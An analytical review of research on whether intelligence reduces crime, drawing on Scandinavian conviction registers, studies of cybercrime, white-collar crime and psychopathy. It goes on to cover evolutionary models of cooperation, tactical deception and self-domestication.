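People with criminal records tend to score lower on intelligence tests than people without them, although in theory greater intelligence could lead a selfish person either into crime or away from it. The reference entry *Intelligence and Crime* puts the average gap at 8 to 10 points of IQ, a scale on which the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The correlation between IQ and criminal behaviour is about −0.20, so differences in test scores account for only about 4 percent of the variation in offending.

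The prudential argument predicts a gap of this kind, but so do several explanations that don't involve fear of the consequences.

### Swedish men and their brothers

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime...* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) used the records of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Nearly all Swedish men then took a cognitive test at about 18, when they reported for military service. The researchers matched the scores with convictions for violent crime up to 2009. They counted robbery, threats and unlawful coercion as violent crimes, along with assault and homicide, but not sexual offences.

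The test scored each man from 1 to 9, with an average of 5, and each point corresponds to about 7.5 IQ points. Among the brothers in the study, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2, and those with a violent conviction averaged 3.8. Those convicted of making threats averaged 3.4.

Frisell and colleagues summarise the relationship with a probit regression coefficient of −0.19. The method assumes that each man has an underlying tendency towards crime, that this tendency follows a bell curve across the population, and that a man is convicted if his tendency exceeds a threshold. Each extra point on the test lowers the tendency by 0.19 standard deviations. For a man with a 6 percent risk of conviction, one more point would go with a risk of about 4 percent.

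Full brothers share parents and usually a home and a neighbourhood, so comparing them removes much of the influence of family. Between full brothers, the coefficient fell to −0.10. The table shows both coefficients applied to a man with a 6 percent risk, close to the average for the full brothers in the study.

| Difference in IQ | Risk using the population coefficient | Risk using the coefficient between brothers |
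|---|---|---|
| 30 points lower | 21% | 12% |
| 15 points lower | 12% | 9% |
| None | 6% | 6% |
| 15 points higher | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| 30 points higher | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Imperfect tests explain part of the fall. A man's score reflects his ability plus some luck on the day. Brothers tend to have similar ability, so comparing them removes much of the variation in ability but none of the luck. If luck makes up 20 percent of the variation in scores across the population, it makes up about 39 percent of the variation between full brothers. This larger share of luck weakens the estimated relationship.

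Frisell and colleagues calculated how far luck alone would shrink the coefficient. Judging by an earlier version of the test, luck probably made up 10 to 20 percent of the variation in scores, which would shrink the coefficient to between −0.17 and −0.14. Luck would have to make up 30 to 40 percent to shrink it to −0.10. The rest of the reduction therefore probably comes from something that brothers share, such as how their parents raised them. After both coefficients are corrected for luck, about 60 to 70 percent of the association remains between brothers.

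Results for half-brothers fit this explanation. The coefficient was −0.13 for those who grew up together and −0.16 for those who grew up apart. By contrast, controlling for family income, single motherhood and town size hardly changed the population figure, so these standard measures seem to miss much of what matters in a family.

Even the figure of −0.10 may not reflect an effect of intelligence. One brother may inherit both higher ability and more self-control than the other, and a childhood illness could both lower a boy's test score and make him more aggressive.

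Swedish registers also cover 495,109 men who had at least one parent with a criminal conviction. Those who scored 7 to 9 were first convicted at 18 to 40 percent of the rate of those who scored 1 to 3, depending on the type of crime (*hazard ratios* of 0.18 to 0.40). The difference was somewhat smaller between brothers. This extends the finding of Frisell and colleagues to non-violent crime, but it is not independent confirmation, because many of these men were also in the group they studied. The pattern was similar among men whose parents had no convictions.

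The argument is about very intelligent agents, so it matters whether the risk of crime keeps falling at the top of the scale. In the Swedish data, the rate of violent convictions fell as scores rose, across the whole range. In *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015), Joseph Schwartz and colleagues studied more than 20,000 Finnish men, nearly all of those born in 1987, according to Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. They found a mostly linear relationship between intelligence and crime, with some signs of a curve at the very lowest and highest scores. But the top score on the Swedish test covers roughly the most able 4 percent of men, so extending the trend to an agent far more intelligent than any of them would be guesswork.

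### Schooling, self-control and lawful work

It is unlikely that most of the pattern arises because getting into trouble disrupts boys' education and lowers their test scores, though this could explain some of it. Among the Swedish men with convicted parents, leaving out anyone convicted before the test hardly changed the results. O'Connell (2023), in *Assessing Patterns of Anti-Social and Risky Behaviour in the Millennium Cohort Study*, mentions a study in which low scores at age three predicted criminal records up to age 30. Frequent offenders in that study had an average IQ of 88, compared with 101 for non-offenders.

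Low ability may still lead to crime partly through school. A boy who keeps failing may play truant, make friends with other truants and leave with few prospects. Lynam, Moffitt and Stouthamer-Loeber tested several explanations in *Explaining the relation between IQ and delinquency* (1993), using data on 13-year-old boys at high risk of delinquency. Race, class and effort on the IQ test did not explain the relationship. School performance appeared to explain it among Black boys but not among white boys. If school is the main route, clever boys may stay out of trouble because they enjoy lessons more, rather than because they think more about the risk of being caught.

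Self-control is harder to separate from intelligence. Psychologists also interviewed the Swedish conscripts and rated their emotional stability, persistence and other qualities useful in a soldier. Among the men with convicted parents, those with the highest ratings had hazard ratios of 0.25 to 0.44 compared with those with the lowest. These ratings predicted convictions almost as well as intelligence did, and correlated with it at 0.39. O'Connell cites a study in which low ability still predicted arrest after controlling for impulsiveness, so self-control may not fully explain the link between intelligence and crime.

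Genes may influence both intelligence and offending. PsyPost's *Sons' intelligence linked to fathers' criminal history* (2014) describes research on more than a million Swedish men, who tended to have lower intelligence test scores if their fathers had criminal records. The researchers attributed this to shared genes rather than to the fathers' behaviour. If the same genes influence test scores and crime separately, raising someone's intelligence by other means might not make them more honest.

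Better lawful prospects could also produce the pattern, which would be consistent with Becker's model of crime. In *Initiation into crime*, Galloway and Pudney (2011) modelled people deciding whether to commit crimes as teenagers and again as adults. Crime leaves less time for education, and a criminal record lowers later pay. Both losses are usually greater for abler teenagers, because they have more to gain from education.

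Suppose two teenagers foresee consequences equally well, but one expects to earn $1 million over a lifetime and the other $2 million. Each can make $30,000 from a series of thefts, with a 20 percent chance of a criminal record that would reduce lifetime earnings by 10 percent. The risk of a record costs the first teenager $20,000 on average, which is less than the thefts bring in, but it costs the second $40,000, so only the second does better to stay honest.

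This explanation partly supports the prudential argument, because the more intelligent teenager is honest out of self-interest. But that teenager is honest because they expect a well-paid career that a criminal record would damage. An equally intelligent person who has retired, or whose clients don't care about criminal records, lacks this reason to be honest.

### Offenders who escape detection

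The *differential detection hypothesis* is that intelligent offenders are under-represented in crime records because they are better at avoiding arrest. Frisell and colleagues think this probably explains part of their result. They suggest less intelligent offenders may be easier to identify, worse at deceiving interrogators and less successful in court.

Galloway and Pudney studied Norwegian men born between 1977 and 1981 who took an ability test for military service. At the age when the risk of a first criminal charge peaked, it was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest-scoring group than in the highest. The differences were largest for theft and violence and smallest for alcohol and drug offences. Any single factor would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole pattern.

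If all these groups offended equally often and the police charged 60 percent of the lowest-scoring offenders, they would have to charge only 10 percent of the highest-scoring ones to produce a sixfold difference. To produce a seventeenfold difference, they would have to charge less than 4 percent.

Repeated offending also makes an arrest likely. If someone commits 20 offences, each with a 10 percent risk of arrest, the chance of at least one arrest is 88 percent. Halving the risk for each offence lowers that chance only to 64 percent. Skill at concealment should therefore distort the records more for people who commit a few carefully chosen crimes than for repeat offenders.

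Galloway and Pudney point out that skill at concealment also gives abler people more reason to offend. In the model, this weakens the tendency of abler teenagers to commit less crime and could reverse it. Crime records would then undercount offenders among clever people while skill at concealment was encouraging more of those people to offend.

Self-reports can avoid the problem because people can admit to crimes that the police never discovered. *IQ and delinquency* (Moffitt and Silva, 1988) compared 13-year-olds in New Zealand who had police records with others who admitted to delinquency but had no record. The two groups' IQ scores did not differ significantly, and both groups scored lower than children with no history of delinquency. This is good evidence against the hypothesis for ordinary juvenile offences, but much weaker evidence about adult fraud, which few 13-year-olds have the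 chance to commit or the skill to hide.

A much larger survey, by contrast, found almost no relation between cognitive ability and antisocial or risky behaviour. O'Connell analysed the answers of 10,127 British 17-year-olds, who reported in private on a tablet whether they had done any of 23 such things. Ability, based on tests between the ages of 5 and about 15, had a correlation of 0.03 with the number of activities reported. After O'Connell controlled for personality and family background, teenagers who scored one standard deviation higher on ability reported about 9 percent more acts on a part of the list that included theft, vandalism and violence. A hyperactivity score one standard deviation higher went with 47 percent more of these acts.

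The list gives equal weight to very different acts. Nearly a quarter of the teenagers had hit or punched someone in the past year, while only 1.6 percent had stolen from somebody and 1.1 percent had used another person's bank card illegally. Teenagers may have lied in their answers, and over 8,000 of the children in the original sample had dropped out of the study. Still, the survey is hard to reconcile with the claim that clever teenagers are generally better behaved.

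Age may explain much of the conflict between this survey and adult conviction records. Fairchild, Goozen and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour*, describe a New Zealand study that separated people into two groups: those whose bad behaviour began in childhood and persisted, and those who began as teenagers. At 15, both groups offended at similar rates, but low verbal IQ was far more common in the persistent group. A survey of teenagers includes many who will soon stop offending, while adult records contain more of those who continue. Many people who begin offending as teenagers also continue into adulthood, however, so the division is not clean.

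### Crimes that reward skill

Most violent crime requires little planning, and much of it brings no profit. A man who starts a bar fight has not weighed the gains from coercion against the risk of retaliation. Fraud and computer crime are better tests of the prudential argument, but most large register studies provide little evidence on them. Galloway and Pudney left out economic offences because there were too few to analyse.

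Schiks, van de Weijer and Leukfeldt (2022), in *High tech crime, high intellectual crime?*, compared 143 Dutch people caught for cybercrime with 143 traditional offenders and 143 people with no criminal record, matched by age, sex and country of birth. All had taken a national school test that correlates highly with IQ, usually at age 11 or 12. The cybercriminals scored higher than the traditional offenders but lower than the non-offenders.

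The test came long before most of the crimes, so a criminal career can't have lowered the scores. But every cybercriminal in the sample had been caught. If those who weren't caught were more intelligent, cybercriminals as a whole might score as high as the non-offenders, or higher. Moffitt and Silva's finding does little to rule this out, because hiding a computer intrusion takes more skill than hiding shoplifting.

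Cybercriminals also seem to have more self-discipline than other offenders. SoS-VO's *Inside the Mind of a Cybercriminal* describes a study by Marleen Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues in which 261 cybercrime suspects were more diligent and better at regulating their behaviour than offline offenders, but less modest and less fearful. The diligence and self-discipline that help a student finish a degree would also help someone spend months breaking into a bank.

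Records of white-collar crime are also hard to interpret because they depend on who has access to money. Treadway, in *Comparing the Cognitive Abilities of Hackers and Non-Hackers Using a Self-Report Questionnaire*, notes that white-collar crime is associated with higher IQ scores and more education. But people usually need a certain kind of job before they can embezzle. Suppose 2 percent of accountants embezzle from their employers and no labourers do, because labourers never handle the accounts. If accountants have higher test scores on average, embezzlers will too, even if the cleverest accountants are the most honest. A fair test would compare people with the same access.

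Adrian Raine and colleagues compared 21 white-collar offenders with 21 other offenders. According to *The analysis of the prefrontal cortex and its facilitator role of violence*, both groups were about 30 years old on average and 86 percent male, and the white-collar offenders had a thicker cortex in several parts of the brain. The white-collar offenders also did better on tests of executive functioning, the mental skills used to plan, switch between tasks and hold back impulses. Their bodies responded more strongly to new sights and sounds.

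The sample was so small that chance could easily have affected these results. The researchers matched the groups for their general level of offending, so the white-collar offenders had also committed ordinary crimes and may not resemble a finance director with an otherwise clean record. The study suggests that people with better planning skills may choose different crimes, but because it had no comparison group of honest people, it doesn't show whether those skills make people more or less likely to offend.

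Blickle and colleagues (2006) gave questionnaires to 76 German white-collar offenders who had been managers and, for comparison, to 150 working managers. The offenders had less self-control and were more narcissistic and more interested in pleasure, but they were also more conscientious. Other studies have tended to find white-collar offenders low in conscientiousness, so that result may not be typical. The study didn't test mental ability, and some of the working managers may have committed crimes without being caught.

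In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist James Oleson asked 465 people with an average IQ of 149 and 756 controls with an average of 115 whether they had committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. Unexpectedly, a larger share of the high-IQ group reported offences, and they reported more of them. For the eight violent offences, they reported more arrests than the controls but fewer convictions, which would fit the idea that intelligence helps people in court.

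We can't estimate from this sample how common crime is among very intelligent people. According to Quartz's *Why do highly intelligent people commit crimes*, most of the high-IQ respondents belonged to a society for people with exceptional scores, and the rest came from elite colleges and prisons. Including prisoners raises the group's crime rate. Members of such a society may be unusual in other ways, and people with a good story to tell may have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire. Oleson surveyed the two groups seven years apart and had to estimate some IQ scores from education or occupation. The controls were themselves well above average, so the survey doesn't cover most of the range in which the Swedish and Norwegian records show crime falling as intelligence rises.

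The share of people who admitted to any white-collar crime was about half in the lowest IQ band and rose by about 3 percentage points with each ten-point band. But these offences also varied in seriousness, and included copying copyrighted material as well as hacking, tax offences and insider dealing.

Oleson also interviewed 44 of the respondents, and suggests in *High-IQ Crime* that very high intelligence may isolate people and weaken the ties to family, work and community that discourage crime. One prisoner had lost a good job at a management consultancy and, at 43, turned to robbing banks. He first did a feasibility study to estimate the likely returns, and he foresaw the risk and decided it was worth taking. The police caught him at the third bank, which he had already decided would be his last, and told him that he would probably have got away with all three if they had not caught him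 that day.

### Psychopathy and the form of harm

Someone who feels little guilt or sympathy comes closer than most people to the selfish agent of the prudential argument. Psychologists call these traits *psychopathy* when they are combined with manipulativeness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. If foresight is enough to restrain a selfish person, more intelligent people with strong psychopathic traits should do less harm than less intelligent people with the same traits.

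The few studies of this question don't support that prediction. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* (2019), González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues tested 269 men aged 18 to 25 in Swedish prisons. The men's total psychopathy scores barely correlated with intelligence, in line with the wider research on exploitative personalities. Men who lacked remorse and empathy scored slightly lower on intelligence, with a correlation of −0.16.

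For most psychopathic traits, intelligence did not change how strongly the trait predicted a history of aggression. The exception was a group of traits including superficial charm, lying and manipulation. Among men of average intelligence, those with more of these traits had been more aggressive, but among men with an IQ below 90, those with more of them had been less aggressive. This difference may not be real, because most of the men had none of these traits, a few extreme cases affected the result, and the whole model explained only 2.9 percent of the variation in aggression.

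González Moraga and colleagues knew of only one earlier test, by Hampton, Drabick and Steinberg, who followed more than 1,000 offenders aged 14 to 17. Those with both high intelligence and strong psychopathic traits reported the most crime. Another study found that psychopathic offenders with high intelligence had started offending earlier and got into more trouble inside and outside institutions.

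All of these studies concern people whom the authorities had already caught. The samples would leave out the cleverest psychopathic people if foresight kept them from committing crimes, and they would also leave out any who committed serious fraud without being caught. The studies therefore can't show how intelligence affects psychopathic people in general, but they do show that it doesn't reliably restrain those who have begun to offend.

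Intelligence may affect the kind of harm people do more than the amount. An angry man may hit someone without thinking, while a robber uses violence to get what he wants. González Moraga and colleagues cite evidence that charm and manipulativeness are associated with the second kind of violence. They mostly measured outbursts, so they could not test whether intelligence makes planned violence more likely.

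A study of prisoners in an American federal prison also suggests that manipulative people may turn to fraud. In *The psychological profile of white collar offenders*, Ragatz, Fremouw and Baker compared 127 white-collar offenders with 86 other prisoners. The white-collar offenders had less criminal lifestyles but scored higher on some psychopathic traits, and 88 of them had also committed other kinds of crime. But nobody has followed a large group of people from childhood to see whether the clever ones replace violence with fraud as they grow up. If the fraud went undetected, such a change would look like an improvement in conviction records.

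### Separating foresight from everything else

The Nordic records support the prudential argument's conclusion as a rough generalisation about the crimes that courts and police deal with, among men who are much weaker than the state. They give much less support to its premises.

Conviction records don't include what offenders gained or how victims responded, so they can't show whether most thefts leave the thief worse off, as premise 3 requires. They also can't show whether people refrained from crime because they foresaw punishment, which would support premises 4 and 5. A man with a high intelligence score and a clean record may have feared prison, disliked hurting people, found it easy to control his temper or had a good job. Comparing siblings doesn't help much, because the more intelligent brother may also be more patient, kinder and better paid.

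To isolate the effect of foresight, researchers would need to see how people of different ability respond when the risk of detection changes and little else does. Suppose a tax authority begins to check freelancers' declared income against their clients' records, but only in some industries. If foresight of punishment keeps people honest, more able freelancers should stop cheating sooner in those industries, and they should cheat at least as much as anyone else where nobody checks. If they are honest because they dislike cheating more or have stronger moral habits, they should be more honest than others in both groups of industries.

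## How evolution links intelligence with cooperation and cheating

Natural selection may partly explain why some people dislike cheating or keep their tempers easily. Some biologists think it also shaped human intelligence, because our ancestors lived among companions who could help or cheat them.

Selection spreads inherited traits that lead to more surviving offspring, whether or not anyone understands why. Suppose hot-tempered men seize more food, so those who survive to have children raise 10 percent more than other men do, but companions kill 15 percent of hot-tempered men before they have children. On average, hot-tempered men then leave 6.5 percent fewer children than other men, and hot tempers become rarer even if no one notices the danger.

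An evolutionary account explains which dispositions spread under past conditions. It doesn't settle what a reasoning agent should do, because few agents aim to have as many descendants as possible. Selection works against cheating that makes a man rich but childless, even though he may have got what he wanted. Conditions also change, so a habit of honesty that helped people in a band of thirty who met every day may not help someone who trades with strangers.

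### The mental demands of returning favours

In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), the biologist Robert Trivers explained how selection could favour helping an unrelated animal. If a favour sets the giver back 1 unit and benefits the receiver by 5, two animals that take turns each gain 4 per exchange. A cheat gains 5 once, then nothing if the other animal notices and stops helping. Trivers applied the idea to fish that clean other fish, the warning cries of birds, and people.

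Reciprocal altruism needs cheap but valuable favours, repeated meetings and some way to detect cheats. Stevens and Hauser (2004), in *Why be nice?*, argue that these simple-looking requirements demand mental abilities that most animals lack. One is patience. They describe the value of a delayed reward as

V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k measures impatience. The reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k.

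| | k | Delay that halves the reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons, for food | 0.67 per second | 1.5 seconds |
| Rats, for food | 0.17 per second | 6 seconds |
| Humans, for money | 0.014 per month | 6 years |

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since people can't eat money and might not wait as long for food when hungry. Patience also depends on the situation. Blue jays strongly prefer immediate food in experiments, yet store acorns in autumn.

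Animals also need to judge whether a partner has returned as much as it received. Rats that must press a key four times for food usually press the right number of times, but when they must press 24 times, they often stop anywhere between 20 and 30. An animal with this sense of number might not notice that a partner had repaid only 20 of 24 items.

Two experiments tested reciprocity more directly. In one, blue jays played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food. They cooperated consistently only if the food built up in transparent tubes over several rounds and the other bird played tit for tat. In the other, cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, could pull a tool that fed an unrelated partner but not themselves. They pulled more often for partners that always pulled for them than for partners that never did. But they pulled less than half the time overall, and less often as each game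 went on. Stevens and Hauser conclude that reciprocal altruism is rare among animals because it is too demanding.

If they are right, intelligence makes possible a form of cooperation that selfish animals could benefit from. But patience, counting and a good memory are equally useful for working out how much an animal can keep back without losing a partner.

### Brains for outwitting companions

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its oxygen. Selection would not favour an organ that uses so much energy unless it brought large benefits. In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates need their intelligence largely to deal with each other. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in the 1980s under the name *Machiavellian intelligence*, the hypothesis that large brains evolved partly because they helped animals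 outwit their companions.

Monkeys can learn to see through a companion's tricks, whereas a nut doesn't become harder to crack once monkeys have learned to crack it. Each improvement in deception therefore makes better detection more useful, and brains may keep growing without deceivers or detectors gaining a lasting advantage.

Byrne and Whiten collected reports of *tactical deception*, in which an animal benefits by using a normal behaviour in a way that another is likely to misread. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* (2017) describes a classic anecdote about a young baboon that gave distress calls near adults holding food, although nobody had attacked it. If a protective relative chases the adult away, the young baboon can take the food.

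Tool use, learning from others and competition for mates may also have favoured large brains. Each of these explanations fits at least some intelligent animals, and it is hard to tell which abilities drove the growth of intelligence and which were by-products.

### Networks that evolve while playing games

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) used a simulation to test whether social dilemmas alone could favour greater intelligence. Each population contained 50 neural networks, simple programs that pass numbers through connected units to reach a decision. A network received both players' payoffs from the last round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next.

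McNally and colleagues measured a network's intelligence by its number of units, which could include up to ten for computing and ten for memory. A network with none of these units repeated its first move forever. Every network played a repeated game against every other, then reproduced in proportion to its average payoff minus a penalty for its intelligence. Random mutations could add or remove units in the offspring. McNally and colleagues ran this process ten times for each of two games, with 50,000 generations per run.

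| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Snowdrift game | 5 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

In the second game, called the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather let the other shovel, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck. So even a selfish player does best by cooperating when the other refuses to.

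The networks evolved many familiar strategies, including versions of tit for tat that waited for two or more defections before retaliating. Some cooperated until they recognised a constant defector and then always defected against it. Others were *false cooperators*, which cooperated at first and then switched to defecting.

In the prisoner's dilemma, selection for intelligence was strongest while cooperation was increasing. Networks that could tell partners apart cooperated with those that cooperated back. Once nearly all networks cooperated, unconditional cooperators could spread too, and their spread let constant defectors and false cooperators return, much as leniency did in Nowak's simulations.

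On average, more intelligent populations cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma, with a rank correlation of −0.23. In the snowdrift game they cooperated very slightly more, with a correlation of 0.009. In both games, cooperation in more intelligent populations reached higher peaks but also varied more.

The negative correlation doesn't prove that adding units makes a population less cooperative. Cooperation can also reduce the number of units, because a population in which nearly everyone cooperates has less use for networks that take resources to maintain, and may lose them. The number of units also measures how complex a network's behaviour can be, not how well it chooses. Still, the simulation doesn't support the idea that selection for intelligence steadily produces more honest populations.

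*Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) modelled agents that could act on intuition or deliberate. Selection favoured either agents that defected without ever deliberating or agents that, much like Hume's sensible knave, cooperated by habit but used deliberation to switch to defection whenever defecting benefited them more.

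### Cooperation as an opportunity for liars

Animals that help only those who help them can protect themselves from open cheats, but this gives cheats a reason to hide their cheating. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, modelled a population with three types. Conditional cooperators give up a payoff of c to give a partner a benefit b, and try not to help defectors. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers also never help, but give up a payoff of d to hide this.

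Cooperators mistakenly help honest defectors in a share s of their meetings with them. A deceiver fools a cooperator with probability q, and if the deception fails, the cooperator still helps by mistake with probability s. Cooperators therefore help deceivers in a share q + s − qs of meetings.

Suppose b is 1.5, c is 0.5, s is 0.2 and d is 0.1. In a population of cooperators, each earns 1 per meeting and a lone honest defector earns only 0.3. A deceiver who fools people 80 percent of the time gets help in 84 percent of meetings and earns 1.16, so deceivers spread. Once they have replaced the cooperators, lying brings no help and only lowers their earnings, so honest defectors take over. If deception works only half the time, a deceiver among cooperators earns 0.8, which is less than the cooperators' 1, so deceivers can't spread.

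Deceivers and cooperators can coexist if people become better at spotting lies as lies become more common. McNally and Jackson considered the case where the chance of fooling someone equals the share of the population that doesn't deceive. With the other values unchanged, the population settles as follows.

| Cost of deceiving | Share of deceivers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.73 |
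| 0.2 | 32% | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.35 |
| Below 0.05 | Honest defectors replace everyone | 0 |

If greater intelligence makes lying easier without making lies equally easier to detect, a population moves down this table and everyone, including the liars, ends up worse off.

McNally and Jackson then compared 24 primate species. They counted how many of three behaviours each species shows: forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for others' young. Species that show more of these behaviours had more records of tactical deception. This remained true after they accounted for evolutionary relationships, how much each species had been studied and the relative size of its neocortex, a part of the brain involved in complex thought.

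Neocortex size had no statistically significant independent effect in this analysis, although Byrne and Nadia Corp had earlier found more deception in primates with a larger neocortex. Almost all the records of deception are anecdotes, and observers may be quicker to see deception in species they consider sociable. McNally and Jackson therefore regard the comparison as initial support for their hypothesis.

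### Hawks and doves

Deceivers can last in a population because they do best when they are rare. The same can be true of bullies, as the *hawk–dove game* shows. The game grew out of work in the 1970s by John Maynard Smith and George Price on how animals fight.

Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 units of reproductive success. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury reduces its reproductive success by 10 units. A dove makes threats but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 10, so each averages −4. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average 1 each.

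If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is

−4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 6p,

and a dove's is 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 0.2. Below 20 percent, hawks do better than doves and become more common. Above it, they meet each other too often and become rarer. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, as long as the injury costs more than the prize is worth.

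At the stable share, hawks and doves both average a payoff of 0.8, although they would all get 1 if everyone were a dove. Raising the penalty for injury to 100 cuts the share of hawks to 2 percent, but no finite penalty eliminates them, because a hawk surrounded by doves almost never has to fight.

An animal that can tell hawks from doves does better than either by attacking only doves and retreating from hawks. When 20 percent of the population are hawks, its average payoff is 1.6, twice that of a hawk or a dove. In this game, intelligence is first useful for choosing victims who won't fight back, though the advantage shrinks as others learn to do the same.

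### Psychopathy as a strategy

Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, applied this reasoning to people with strong psychopathic traits, who make up an estimated 3 to 4 percent of men and less than 1 percent of women. A charming cheat can find plenty of victims when nearly everyone is honest, but fewer once cheats are common and people grow wary. Selection could therefore maintain a small number of cheats indefinitely.

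Mealey distinguished two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths inherit an inability to feel guilt, love or empathy, and she expected every culture to contain a few of them. Secondary sociopaths have normal emotions but learn to cheat because of circumstances such as poverty, inconsistent discipline or rejection by other children. She expected their numbers to vary from one society to another.

On this account, the strategy doesn't depend on superior foresight. Primary sociopaths have trouble learning from punishment, though they learn well in other ways. Psychopathic traits also have little relation to test scores. Mealey expected sociopaths to do better than average in a prisoner's dilemma when partners rotate at random, and worse when people can choose their partners. The two studies available at the time couldn't test this because they had paired sociopaths with each other.

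The low frequency of sociopathy is weak evidence for the theory. A prize of 2 and an injury loss of 57 would produce a share of 3.5 percent, but nobody has measured the real gains and losses. Crusio (1995), in *The sociopathy of sociobiology*, called Mealey's evolutionary reasoning logically flawed and thought Mealey had read too much into the genetic evidence. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 60 percent of the variation in repeated property crime, but genes also contribute to many disorders that bring no advantage. Crusio (2004), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, added that at least one other hypothesis explains the same data equally well.

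Researchers have looked for evidence on whether psychopathy is an evolved strategy or a disorder. Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2013), in *Psychopathy, adaptation, and disorder*, defend their earlier finding that psychopathy is associated with less violence against genetic relatives. They interpret this as favouritism towards kin, which would be expected of an evolved strategy but not of a disorder. But someone who uses violence for profit may attack strangers simply because strangers have more to steal.

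*Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation* (March 2026) uses prisoner's dilemma experiments with people and computers to argue for a different version of the theory, in which cooperative societies contain a minority of psychopathic acts rather than a minority of psychopaths. The hawk–dove game allows either, because its arithmetic is the same whether a fifth of the animals always fight or every animal fights a fifth of the time. If this version is right, the exceptions that tempt Hume's knave also tempt many ordinary people.

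### Groups that killed their bullies

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that bullied males among our ancestors, unlike doves in the hawk–dove game, formed alliances and began to kill the most aggressive male in their group. An alliance that could safely kill the strongest man could kill anybody, so a reputation for selfishness became dangerous as well. Over many generations, this would have favoured people who shared food and followed the group's norms.

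Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, asks why chimpanzees have not changed in the same way, since they also kill members of their own groups. Boehm had collected 13 cases of chimpanzees ganging up on a male in their group, and Wrangham found little sign of planning in them. The top-ranking male was an attacker in six cases and the victim in only three. Whoever led the attack always ended up with the top rank, so these attacks rewarded bullies.

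Hunter-gatherers, by contrast, may agree in advance that someone should die and appoint a killer, often one of the victim's relatives, to ambush him. The victim has no time to gather allies, and the killer runs little risk. Wrangham thinks this became possible once language was good enough for people to conspire. New weapons explain the timing less well, because people had sophisticated spears by 400,000 years ago and arrows appeared only about 60,000 to 70,000 years ago.

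Wrangham dates the first signs of change to about 300,000 years ago. Human faces became shorter, teeth smaller and bodies lighter, as happened in many animals that people domesticated. Wrangham calls the human version *self-domestication*. Modern humans also differ from Neanderthals in genes that affect how the face develops and possibly how aggressive people are. At least 12,000 generations have passed since the changes began. If hot-tempered people had left 0.1 percent fewer children in each generation, their numbers relative to everyone else would have fallen to less than a hundred-thousandth of the starting level.

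Selection of this kind works mainly against *reactive aggression*, an emotional response to a threat. *Honor in the Wild* (2023) contrasts it with *proactive aggression*, a deliberate attack in pursuit of a reward, and links the growth of self-control to less reactive and more proactive aggression. People who could control their tempers were better at cooperating and at organising executions. Groups could also use these skills against a rival or someone they blamed for bad luck.

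Boehm's account is one of the better cases for premise 2 of the prudential argument, because the bully was killed for his bullying. But he was killed because his victims could plan together. A selfish man who was equally good at planning would have tried to lead the alliance, and then his own thefts might have gone unpunished.

Much of this history is uncertain. Nobody knows how often people executed each other in the distant past, and theorists have not worked out formally when followers gain by killing a leader who may also be useful to them. About 5 percent of fossil skulls have injuries in both modern humans and Neanderthals, so the skulls don't show a fall in violence. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reviews nine explanations of self-domestication, including women's choice of mates. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development*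 (2026) mentions changes in diet, a worsening climate, new territories and shared childcare as possible causes.

Bonobos are another reason for caution about the role of intelligence, because they have smaller brains than chimpanzees, their closest relatives, but are much less aggressive. Female bonobos routinely join together to defeat aggressive males, even though they have no language in which to plan a killing.

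### Honest dealing with a small brain

Some animals with small brains cooperate well, which suggests that cooperation doesn't depend mainly on intelligence. Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger fish, but they prefer the nourishing mucus that protects the larger fish's skin. The 2017 study found that cleaner wrasse adjust the quality of their service to manage their reputation. A fish can do this by following a simple rule, such as biting less when other customers are near, without understanding why the rule works.

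Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment with flycatchers, small birds that nest in pairs. Each of 32 pairs could help drive an owl away from neighbours who had helped them before or from neighbours who had not. Thirty pairs helped the helpful neighbours, two stayed at their nests and none helped the unhelpful ones. This looks like reciprocal altruism in a bird with a very small brain, at least when it has few neighbours to remember and favours are returned quickly.

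According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Biological Altruism*, reciprocal altruism can evolve among animals that don't recognise each other individually, if each deals with only one or a few others in its life. Intelligence therefore matters most where animals have many partners and must remember how each one behaved.

Deception may not need a large brain. *Catch me if you can* (2024) describes wild mice that dodge in such varied ways that they may be deceiving on purpose, though flexible behaviour alone can't prove intent.

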